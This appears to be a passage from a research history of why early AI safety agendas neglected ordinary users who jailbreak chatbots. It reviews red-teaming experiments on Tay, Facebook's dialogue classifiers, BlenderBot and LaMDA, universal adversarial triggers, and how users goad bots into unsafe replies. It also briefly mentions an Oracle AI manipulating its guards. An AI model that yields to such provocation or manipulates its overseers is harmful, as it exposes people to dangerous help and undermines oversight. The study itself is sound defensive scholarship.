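OpenAI's experience suggests that misuse was hard to recognise partly because the company had expected other kinds. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and malware, but it also encountered people advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried allowing longer texts, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

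These were only the people OpenAI caught, and a skilled propagandist is harder to catch than someone who advertises miracle cures. The original fear of propaganda also had some basis. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* mentions a Middlebury study that found GPT-3 could write text capable of radicalising people, and a Georgetown University group that used it to produce misinformation. Still, anyone who had planned only for propagandists would have been badly prepared for the misuse OpenAI found.

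### Paying people to attack

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that developers ask people to act as malicious users, to find misuse the developers can't predict themselves. This was one of ten ways they recommended for developers to back up their promises with evidence. Their broader concern was that companies had published many ethical principles that outsiders couldn't check.

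"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that red teams look for both accidental failures and opportunities for deliberate misuse. It argued that a red team may find it easier to think like an attacker if its members didn't build the system. It also considered existing red-teaming methods insufficient for AI. Few AI developers had the necessary expertise, so the report asked companies to share their tools and experience.

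They also recommended trying bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems. Software companies already paid for reports of security flaws. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) cites an early example from July 2021, when Twitter offered bounties for finding biases in the program that cropped its users' pictures. Twitter was looking for unintended harm. A developer can only sensibly offer a bounty for jailbreaks after deciding what its model should refuse.

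Red-teaming a chatbot that refused some requests would very likely have revealed jailbreaks, and some chatbot researchers were already asking people to provoke their models. But developers would still have needed a way to fix the weaknesses they found. The three software recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concern records of how developers build and use a system, methods for understanding how it works, and protection of private data. These are useful, but none is a method for making a model resist malicious users.

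### From surveys of harm to a technical problem

Two large surveys in 2021 listed misuse among the risks of language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, describes 21 risks in six groups, one of which is malicious use. Its examples of malicious use are disinformation, fraud and manipulation, code for cyberattacks, and surveillance and censorship. For each of these, the user needs only a capable model that follows instructions and has no restriction to get around.

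*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, is about models that people train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It defines misuse much as Stamos defined abuse, as harm that someone does with a model that works as intended, so the definition excludes defeating a model's refusals. Its discussion of security comes closer to that problem. The documentation of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, rules out face recognition, yet people can adapt the model for it. They can get around this restriction only because it is written in a document rather than built into the model.

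By 2024, getting around a model's restrictions was a research problem of its own. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They were alarmed that models were progressing so fast while the technical tools for assuring their safety were missing, and observed that large language models pose many new problems that earlier agendas, including *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, don't discuss.

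Anwar and colleagues include jailbreaks among the 18 challenges and group them with the technical problems of building and deploying models. One difficulty they list is that a model's input has no robust levels of privilege. The developer's instructions and the user's message both reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the developer's when the two conflict. They treat malicious use as a separate challenge and group it with social questions such as effects on employment. It includes cyberattacks, surveillance, and biological and chemical weapons.

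They also define alignment by what the developer intends rather than what the user intends, a question the alignment agendas had left open. An aligned system can therefore refuse to help the fraudster. Their definition of safety, however, still covers only unintended harm.

Developers have since begun testing whether their models resist malicious users. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes how the company had outsiders check whether its o1 models withstood jailbreaks before it released them. Customers are still responsible for some of the work, as they were in 2020. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to test their own applications against people who try to break them.

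## What had experiments shown about users who provoke chatbots?

By the end of 2021, experiments had shown that ordinary people could make chatbots misbehave just by talking to them. Retraining a system on their attempts made it harder to provoke, but some attempts still succeeded. Most of this evidence came from researchers who built dialogue systems and was about offensive language. Very little of it was about users who wanted practical help with a crime.

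Users often provoked chatbots. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju et al., 2020) cites a 2015 comparison in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another human. Studies from 2005 and 2008 suggested that humans may abuse the bot without provocation in one conversation in ten. Other researchers compared ways for a bot to respond to abuse, including jokes, changes of subject and polite refusals. They treated refusal as a way to handle harassment, and the bot had no dangerous help to withhold.

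### A day on Twitter

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24 that picked up habits of speech from people on Twitter. Ingram reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) that by the next day Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer in its replies to users. Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

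In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. It had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and put Tay through stress tests. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, and called its failure to foresee this one a "critical oversight". But the stress tests aimed to make talking to Tay a positive experience, rather than to find out what a hostile user could do. Some 40 million people in China were already using Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, apparently with great success, but Microsoft could learn little from this about how Twitter users would behave.

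Microsoft didn't explain in its apology what weakness the attackers exploited. MIT Technology Review attributed some of the trouble to Tay repeating users' comments. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, put more weight on the fact that Tay learned from its conversations. The difference matters for later chatbots because a model like GPT-2, which had finished its training, couldn't pick up bad habits from its users, but a model doesn't need to learn anything to repeat an insult.

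Miller and colleagues concluded that nobody can be confident about how software that learns from the public will behave, so its developers should expect attacks like this one. They didn't accept this uncertainty as an excuse. They wanted developers to control what such software first learns from, to test and filter it more than ordinary software, and to be open about what they don't know. They also called for review boards like those that oversee experiments on people.

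They also argued that Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely on its first day. The public would then have seen none of the offensive posts, and the attackers wouldn't have known whether they had succeeded. This was practical for one Twitter account, but would be much less so for a service that holds millions of private conversations. A developer who accepted the general advice to expect attacks would still have needed a way to find them before launch.

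### Three rounds against a classifier

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes work at Facebook AI Research on a classifier that sorts messages into safe and offensive. A developer can apply such a classifier to users' messages or to a chatbot's.

The researchers trained the first version of the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. A message counted as offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn five points per round, with two tries for each point, but the points were worth no money. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on most of them and started another round, in which messages had to get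 past both the original classifier and the newest one. They ran three rounds and, for comparison, also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

People wrote differently when they had to beat a classifier. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of the ordinary ones contained profanity, but none from the first adversarial round did. About twice as many of the adversarial messages contained negations (23% against 12%), and more used figurative language, such as a remark about snakes hiding in the grass. More also required knowledge of the world, for example that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

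In the tests, nine messages in ten were harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall $R$, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is low if either $P$ or $R$ is low. As a percentage, it came out as follows for four of the classifiers:

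| Test messages | Trained on ordinary data | Retrained after round 1 | Retrained after round 2 | Retrained after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| All three rounds | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The final classifier had an F1 score of 67.6 across all the adversarial rounds, compared with 41.8 for the classifier trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The published rates imply that the final classifier caught 195 of the 300 offensive messages and the other caught 86. The final classifier also wrongly flagged more of the 2,700 harmless messages, 82 compared with 26. On the original Wikipedia comments, its F1 score was 78.0, down from 83.4 for the first version.

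The two zeros in the table result from how the researchers collected the messages. A message entered round 2 only if the classifier retrained after round 1 had labeled it safe, so that classifier's recall and F1 score on round 2 had to be zero. The same happened to the next classifier on round 3.

The zeros show that people could still find a thousand messages that beat each retrained classifier, but not that retraining was useless, because the test leaves out all the attempts that failed. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, when only about 18% of the messages they tried got past both classifiers.

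Results from the third round show how much the selection of test messages matters. The classifier retrained after round 1 caught 22 of the 100 offensive test messages from round 3, while its successor caught none. The older classifier scored higher only because workers in that round had picked messages that its successor missed, whether or not the older one would catch them.

The final classifier's score of 67.6 makes it look better than it was, for a related reason. Workers had chosen the test messages to beat earlier classifiers, and the final one had trained on similar messages from the same rounds. It would also have scored zero on a fourth round of messages chosen to beat it.

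Dinan and colleagues ran a new attack on the classifier in a different setting. Workers saw part of a friendly conversation between two people and had to continue it with an offensive reply that got past the classifier. Their average score rose to 2.89 points because they could now use the context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but cruel as an answer to someone asking whether to hurt themselves. A classifier trained on 2,400 such replies had an F1 score of 66.4 with the earlier conversation and 59.0 without it.

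### Getting the bot to say it

In this experiment, people wrote the offensive messages themselves. A jailbreaker instead wants the model to write something forbidden. Xu and colleagues, also at Facebook, studied that situation in October 2020 by asking crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and estimated how many people would object to it.

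The workers produced 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. If the bots wrote half of all the utterances, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive. The bot wrote at least one offensive reply in 79% of the dialogues. These figures cover many bots, including one the researchers had deliberately made hostile, so they don't describe any particular product.

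Workers got better at provoking unsafe replies with practice. The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation, and the researchers thought this was because workers discovered that bot's weaknesses. Workers also improved from one conversation to the next, and those who did well the first time were more likely to return. Many began by swearing, which existing classifiers easily detect. When the researchers changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics instead, workers wrote fewer offensive messages but drew more of them from the bots.

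The main bot was BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on Reddit discussions and then on politer conversations written for the purpose. When the researchers gave it the openings of friendly conversations, an automatic classifier flagged 1.8% of its replies, compared with 8.1% for the model trained only on Reddit. But on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot, human judges found 55.0% of BlenderBot's replies acceptable, compared with 57.2% of the Reddit model's. The politer training had improved the bot's average performance but not its worst-case performance, when users were hostile.

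Xu and colleagues tried two main defences. The first was a separate classifier that checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the bot changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as the singer Gary Numan. The second trained the bot to change the subject without a separate classifier. The researchers used a classifier to flag training examples, then replaced the replies in those examples with a change of subject. They wanted this defence partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove a separate classifier.

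The separate classifiers worked better:

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Preferred over plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 55.0% | – |
| Changes of subject trained in | 75.6% | 46% |
| Classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 55% |
| New classifier, without the goading data | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on the goading data | 94.4% | 47% |
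| The same, plus a detector for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |

The last column shows how the defences affected engagingness. Judges read two conversations and chose the bot they would rather talk to for a long time. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so these defences did not clearly make the bot less engaging. Some other versions were less engaging. Judges preferred plain BlenderBot 63% to 37% over a version that only avoided sensitive topics, and 60% to 40% over one that had learned to give a bland apology instead of changing the subject.

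The 94.4% means 10 of 180 replies were still unacceptable, down from 81. When a tester asked the defended bot whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, it answered that it didn't know if it could. Xu and colleagues asked whether even their best failure rate, 3.4%, was low enough to release a bot. They doubted that anyone could build a perfectly safe bot without solving artificial intelligence as a whole.

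The real failure rate could also be higher, because the researchers had fixed the 180 conversations in advance. The people in them had been provoking a range of bots, and each defended bot only had to supply the next reply. A user talking to the defended bot can react when it changes the subject and try something else, as the workers learned to do during data collection. Still, bots with safety classifiers were harder to provoke at that stage than bots without them.

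### Misspellings, strange strings and sentence openings

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) had tested much simpler changes to what a user types in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*. They took 20 sentences, made 1,000 versions of each with one character added, removed or replaced, and fed them to bots trained on Reddit discussions. For the bot that talked about films, the altered sentences had an average similarity to the originals of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the similarity of the replies was only 0.67. In one case, a missing letter in a film's title turned an enthusiastic reply into a lukewarm one. This shows that the bots were fragile, although a changed opinion about a film is harmless. They also described a more serious attacker, who questions a home assistant to extract a password that it overheard and was later trained on. They proposed that researchers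 look for guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe reply.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used an automated search to find short strings that make a model fail whatever text they accompany. With one type of string added, a model's accuracy at recognising when one sentence follows from another fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another type made GPT-2 produce racist text even when the surrounding text had nothing to do with race. The search needed full access to a model's inner workings, which ordinary users don't have. But the strings also worked on other models, so an attacker could find one on a public model and use it elsewhere. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that similar strings for attacking text classifiers are meaningless, so people can easily spot them. That helps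 only if someone checks the text, and a malicious user has no reason to avoid odd-looking prompts.

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of sentence openings for testing how easily language models produce toxic text. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, training on cleaned-up text reduced the toxic content that models produced unprompted, but certain openings could still elicit it. Further training on non-toxic text worked better than methods that steer a model's style as it writes. The openings came from existing web pages, whose writers weren't trying to make a model fail, so the experiment is better evidence of how models continue text than of what a determined user can make them produce. Still, the results suggest that removing bad examples from the training data isn't enough, as Xu and colleagues also concluded. They added that a bot trained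 only on polite text has never learned how to answer a hostile message.

### Attacks on LaMDA

In January 2022, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues) reported tests of a much larger chatbot, which Google had built with up to 137 billion parameters. Testers held about 8,000 conversations with it. Some were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and in the rest the testers tried to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn. The testers included Google employees and crowdworkers, and they knew that the bot had no safety filter on.

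Other crowdworkers then judged the replies against a list of safety rules. The researchers used these judgements to train LaMDA to rate its own drafts, so that it could write several replies, discard those it rated unsafe and send the best of the rest. On 1,458 turns from hostile conversations kept out of the training, the share of safe replies rose from 88.0% to 95.2%, so the number of unsafe ones fell from about 175 to about 70. Without this training, a larger model was only slightly safer. The version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%, about 3 points below the largest.

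Thoppilan and colleagues noted that most of their testers found common problems, but few found the rare ones that might do the most damage. The researchers recommended continuous testing by a larger and more varied group, with rewards for finding new problems. They called adversarial testing of large language models an open problem.

### Rude replies and dangerous help

Besides offensive language, LaMDA's rules prohibited explicit instructions for harmful activities, such as violent assault, and personal information that could help someone commit fraud. In one example, published ten months before ChatGPT's release, a user asks how to poison a girlfriend. The untrained model starts discussing the practicalities, while the trained one refuses, telling the user not to do it and asking what the problem is.

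The published scores don't show how well such refusals held up, because the researchers combined the results for all their rules into a single figure. A reply could count as unsafe for explaining how to hurt someone, but also for containing profanity, investment advice or an opinion on a political party. The researchers listed malicious uses of LaMDA as a subject for future work.

Dinan et al. and Xu et al. focused mainly on offensive language, so a polite fraudulent letter would probably pass by their standard. Xu et al.'s detector for sensitive topics covered drugs and medical advice, but it was meant to keep the bot out of delicate conversations, whatever the user intended.

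Their procedure would also apply to requests for dangerous help. Whatever the model is supposed to refuse, a developer can ask people to attack it, retrain it on the attacks that worked, and repeat. Judging the responses would be harder, because almost any crowdworker can recognise an insult, but it takes a chemist to say whether instructions would really produce a poison.

Some dialogue researchers cite the safety agendas. Henderson and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Thoppilan and colleagues cite "Alignment of Language Agents" on the danger of specifying the wrong objective, and describe their own safety work as broadly a form of value alignment. Neither Dinan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues cite any of the agendas, although both groups worked on adversarial robustness.

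The agendas published by 2017 came too early to draw on any of these experiments, though Tay had already failed when *Concrete Problems* appeared. In late 2021, Askell and colleagues used the dialogue and toxicity research, taking the sentence openings for their toxicity test from RealToxicityPrompts. Xu and colleagues had people try to provoke BlenderBot a year earlier, but Askell and colleagues did not report doing the same with their own assistant.

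## Why did deliberate misuse by ordinary users get so little weight?

By the end of 2021, experiments had shown that ordinary people could make chatbots misbehave by talking to them, but the research agendas had made almost no use of that evidence. The table below covers ten agendas, including the five that Critch and Krueger compared in ARCHES in 2020. It counts only people with ordinary access to a system, so an agenda that discusses only intruders or thieves is not marked "yes".

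| Agenda | Mention of a malicious user | Research problem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | No | No | No |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | No, only intruders | No, only security against intruders | No |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | No, only spammers and an enemy army | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | No, only criminals who fool a system or build one | No | No |
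| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | No, only a hostile program | No, only robustness to such programs | A game in which a program hides the reward |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | No | No | No |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Barely: unspecified people who interact with a released system | Partly: helping developers prevent harmful uses | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, as out of scope | No | No |
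| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes: detecting misuse | No |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Yes: someone who asks for help with a bomb | Partly: the assistant should refuse | Partly: fixed questions, with no attempt to get round a refusal |

The agendas give some reasons for their choice of subject, and a few researchers have since described what people believed at the time. The rest has to be inferred from what the agendas said and when they were written. Seven explanations are worth testing. Several would explain why misuse in general got little attention, but the agendas do mention terrorists, hackers and criminals, so a good explanation also has to account for why they gave so little weight to ordinary customers misusing a system they had legitimate access to.

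### There was little to break

One explanation is that models trained to refuse hardly existed before late 2021, so users had few refusals to get around. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. Askell and colleagues, who came closest to describing jailbreaks, were also the ones who wanted an assistant that refuses, which fits this explanation.

If this is right, it explains why ordinary users in particular were neglected. A thief who copies a model can train it to stop refusing requests, and a government that builds its own model never has to train it to refuse, so researchers could worry about both before refusals existed.

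The lack of refusals explains only why these agendas left out jailbreaks. A model that never refuses is easier to abuse than one that sometimes does, so the lack of refusals was a reason to worry more about malicious users. Leike and colleagues came close to discussing deliberate misuse in 2018, when they wrote that "there are emails that a personal assistant should never write". They grouped such emails with a robot injuring a bystander and a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients, as outcomes so harmful that an agent has to avoid them altogether. They asked how an agent could learn about such dangers without trying them, and how it could cope with surprises or hostile inputs that might make it cause one unintentionally, but they didn't consider a user who wants such an email written.

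By October 2020, there was also a safeguard to break. Xu and colleagues at Facebook had trained chatbots to change the subject and paid people to provoke them. The late-2021 agendas came out about a year later, so this explanation fits the early agendas well but the last ones rather poorly.

### Researchers pictured robots

At the time, Amodei and colleagues judged that systems which only make recommendations could do little harm. They named three trends that made accidents more pressing, which were reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. A program that answers typed questions does not require any of these. For concreteness, they chose to concentrate on reinforcement-learning agents and on systems that learn from labelled examples.

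Looking back at this work in 2021, Kenton and colleagues suggested that language systems had received little attention "perhaps" because people thought them fairly harmless. They noted that another overview of AI safety, by Ortega and Maini in 2018, took its examples from video games and gridworlds. They were right to be tentative, since they were guessing at other people's motives from the examples those people chose.

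Games made it hard to think about users because they had no users in them. The experimenter wrote the reward and the agent pursued it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) explains that it left out several problems, including some with multiple agents, because they were harder to represent on a grid, not because they were unimportant. A user who lies about why they want something would presumably have been even harder to represent.

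Kenton and colleagues' paper is the best counterexample to the explanation that misuse got little weight mainly because researchers pictured AI as robots. They rejected the idea that text is harmless and wrote an agenda about systems that produce only text, yet they still put malicious use out of scope. Picturing robots also doesn't seem to have stopped other researchers from studying misuse. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues described a scenario in which an ordinary customer buys a cleaning robot to kill a finance minister.

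Some researchers did take the dangers of text seriously. Kenton and colleagues call a 2012 paper by Armstrong and others on "Oracle AI" foundational for their own. An Oracle AI only answers questions, but Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that it would be at least as intelligent as a human, and concluded that it would still be dangerous. One fear is that it might manipulate the people guarding it into giving it control of machinery. Researchers who worried about text could therefore overlook malicious users too, because they saw the user as a victim.

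### Misuse was somebody else's subject

Classifying AI risks as accidents or misuse also divided the researchers into two groups. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that these groups consulted different experts. People worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can be used to heal or kill, and discussed whether someone should review AI papers before publication. People worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers, and wanted systems that humans could understand and that wouldn't fail catastrophically "when errors or new circumstances arise".

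Neither of these groups focused on the person who keeps rewording a request until a model complies. This is plainly misuse, but reviewing papers before publication won't stop it. Most of the remedy has to come from engineers, who were preparing for errors and new circumstances.

The explanation with the most direct support in the agendas is that researchers thought other people were already dealing with misuse. Amodei and colleagues listed security and abuse as neighbouring topics, and Kenton and colleagues presented their paper as complementary to work on malicious use, citing Brundage and colleagues.

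Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third way of looking at risk, which they called structural, for cases where changing one person's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. Their main example is a common interpretation of the First World War, in which Europe's railway timetables helped cause the war by forcing countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

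A structural view of risk, which considers the incentives and conditions around a technology as well as the person misusing it, would have suited jailbreaks quite well. Banning the person who invented a prompt achieves little once thousands of others have copied it, and a company that fears its competitors may release a model before anyone has tested it properly. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who proposed this view, wrote about nuclear deterrence, cyber operations, monopolies and lost jobs, and didn't apply it to ordinary users.

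David Krueger, who worked on two of the agendas in the table, later criticized the division between accident and misuse in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. (An x-risk, or existential risk, threatens human extinction or something comparably bad.) One reader took him to mean that much of the danger may come from negligence, which sits between the two categories. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that calling a product failure an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Releasing a chatbot that strangers can easily use for fraud can fairly be called negligence. Only the fraudster intends the harm, so a researcher who has to choose one category will leave out either the company's negligence or the fraudster's intent.

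The problem with this explanation is that the two groups knew each other. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had worked in both. Amodei and colleagues thanked Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, for helpful discussions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell. These people must have known what problems the others were working on, though people may be more willing to leave a problem alone when they know a colleague is working on it.

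Division of labour can explain why alignment researchers passed over misuse of every kind, but not why the people they left it to did so few experiments on users. As late as 2024, Anwar and colleagues found a "significant gap" between general statements of concern about malicious use and rigorous research on it, which they thought was holding back the development of defences.

### Misalignment seemed graver, or more neglected

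Several authors said they were thinking about the distant future. In 2017, Leike and colleagues chose their gridworld problems with very powerful agents in mind, and described them as complementary to the short-term problems of deploying existing systems. A year later, Leike and colleagues wrote that alignment becomes more important as performance increases, and that a method that can't keep up is only a stopgap. They also said they were looking for neglected problems, as MIRI had. Hendrycks and colleagues said they emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks".

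But the authors often denied that they were ranking anything. Critch and Krueger left out many social issues and wrote that the omission was "in no way intended as an appraisal of their importance". Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on security. Such statements are easy to write, but researchers have limited time, so their choice of problem is probably better evidence of what they thought mattered.

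If fear of extinction drew researchers to misalignment, they mostly kept it out of their agendas. In the preface to ARCHES (2020), Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested that many academics avoided the subject because of its association with science fiction, and that authors used smaller, present-day problems to make their work concrete. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had said they thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative and was unnecessary for discussing accidents productively.

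So the motive may have been there without appearing on the page. That is plausible, and it also makes the explanation hard to refute.

Another possible cause, which Critch and Krueger mention, is that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. They quote a 2018 proposal in which computing researchers compared this to doctors describing a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. The lack of such a habit may well explain why ordinary machine-learning papers said little about misuse, but it can't explain much about safety agendas, whose purpose was to discuss harm.

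A preference for grave or neglected problems does not explain why researchers gave ordinary users in particular so little weight. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot could cause a catastrophe without stealing anything. Judging by the table, malicious users were also a neglected problem, so researchers looking for one had good reason to study them.

### Providers could choose their customers

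Before November 2021, OpenAI approved GPT-3's customers and reviewed their applications. Under that arrangement, a malicious user looks like someone better screening might have kept out. This explanation applies to ordinary users rather than intruders, who don't apply for accounts.

Reliance on hosted services to control misuse can't explain the agendas of 2014 to 2018, because researchers had no such services to rely on then. The evidence that it explains the later agendas is thin. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest when they suggest that limiting queries might make a system defensible, but they were discussing attacks on a model, and they still asked for research on detecting malicious use.

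OpenAI, which ran the controls, didn't think them sufficient either, since it regarded open-ended applications as especially easy to misuse.

Access control may also have mattered because it kept the evidence of misuse inside one company. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that deploying its models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. A university researcher drafting an agenda in 2020 could read about Tay or pay people to attack a bot, but had no logs showing what thousands of strangers were trying to do with GPT-3, such as generate advertisements for dubious medicines. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't account for agendas written by people at OpenAI. It could help explain why ordinary users in particular got little weight, since anyone could read about terrorists and propagandists in the newspapers.

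### Better models would be harder to fool

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that safety researchers often assumed systems would become robust as they became more capable. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* paraphrases the attitude as "more capable models won't be fooled like this", and rejects it. Much of the evidence that researchers held this belief comes from later recollection. Both pieces were also written to persuade people to work on robustness, which gave their writers some reason to make the opposing view sound complacent.

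Statements from the period are milder. In 2017, Leike and colleagues argued only that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems. In 2018, Leike and colleagues noted that machine-learning models are vulnerable to altered inputs, and called this "relevant but not contradictory" to their assumption that a machine can learn what its user wants. They carried on despite the weakness, which does not mean they expected it to disappear.

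In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI observes that more computing power and data had more or less solved some problems that had resisted over a decade of research. Someone who had watched that happen could reasonably expect scaling to solve robustness too.

The best counterexample is how Hendrycks and colleagues chose research problems in 2021. They looked for cases where greater capability would probably make systems less safe, or where the problem would otherwise get harder during the decade. They included adversarial robustness, adding that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks.

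In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini said that the field had made very limited progress in ten years, despite producing more than nine thousand papers by Carlini's count. The standard example was a photograph of a tabby cat that a model recognised with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini admitted that nobody was going to carry out this attack in practice and that it was "not a real threat".

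Researchers kept working on such pictures partly because they could measure the results. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the error. Training adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller, and an attack adjusts the input to make it larger:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y), \qquad x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y),$$

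where $\eta$ is the size of each step. So anyone who can train a model in this way can also attack it.

People still got it wrong. Carlini describes a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose from 92% to around 100% under attack, when a working attack should have lowered it. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack moved the input in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

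Jailbreaks have no obvious loss function $\ell$, since nobody has a formula that equals 1 when a text explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An attacker also can't change a word by a hundredth, as they can a pixel's value. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that work on language models now faces problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve. Researchers who liked exact problems therefore had a good reason to keep working on adversarial images, even if they had no faith in bigger models.

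Carlini advised avoiding any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, "because if it is, you're going to lose". An alignment researcher who had followed that advice in 2018 would have left jailbreaks alone, expecting to fail. The advice was about which problems researchers could solve, not which ones would cause trouble.

Researchers' optimism or pessimism can explain only why they neglected people who attack a model through its inputs, whether spies or teenagers, and not why they neglected people who abuse a model that follows their instructions. Greater capability makes that second kind of abuse more effective, and nobody seems to have thought otherwise.

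### The expected attackers were professionals

Misuse researchers wrote mainly about states, criminals, terrorists and propagandists. As an explanation, this risks being circular, because it restates the neglect of ordinary users. It explains more if researchers also assumed that the danger depends on the most capable attacker, so that many amateurs add little to it. On that assumption, it was reassuring that the people discussing GPT-2 on extremist forums seemed to be amateurs.

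The assumption is reasonable for bombs, where a thousand incompetent people may never produce one that works. It is wrong for anything that one person can find and everyone else can copy. If each user has a probability $p$ of stumbling on a working jailbreak, the chance that at least one of $N$ users finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose $p$ is one in a million for developers and ordinary users alike. With 10,000 approved developers, the chance that at least one finds it is about 1%. With 100 million users, about 100 people will find it, and only one of them needs to post it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after its release, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

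Of the seven explanations, this one is the most specific to ordinary users. Unlike the division of labour, it fits both the misuse research and the alignment agendas. But no author seems to have written that crowds don't matter, so the assumption is an inference from the attackers they described.

Solaiman and colleagues did include unskilled and merely curious people among their malicious actors in 2019. Ordinary Twitter users had goaded Tay into offensive posts even before *Concrete Problems* appeared, so nobody who wrote an agenda after that could fairly call such behaviour unforeseeable.

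Tay is weaker evidence about later misuse. The users who attacked it wanted it to post insults in public, and they embarrassed Microsoft. They weren't trying to get useful help from Tay, which could offer little. Microsoft's other chatbot, XiaoIce, had apparently avoided comparable trouble. Someone who weighed both cases in 2016 could have concluded that Microsoft had been unlucky with Tay or had built it badly.

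### What a reader could have known

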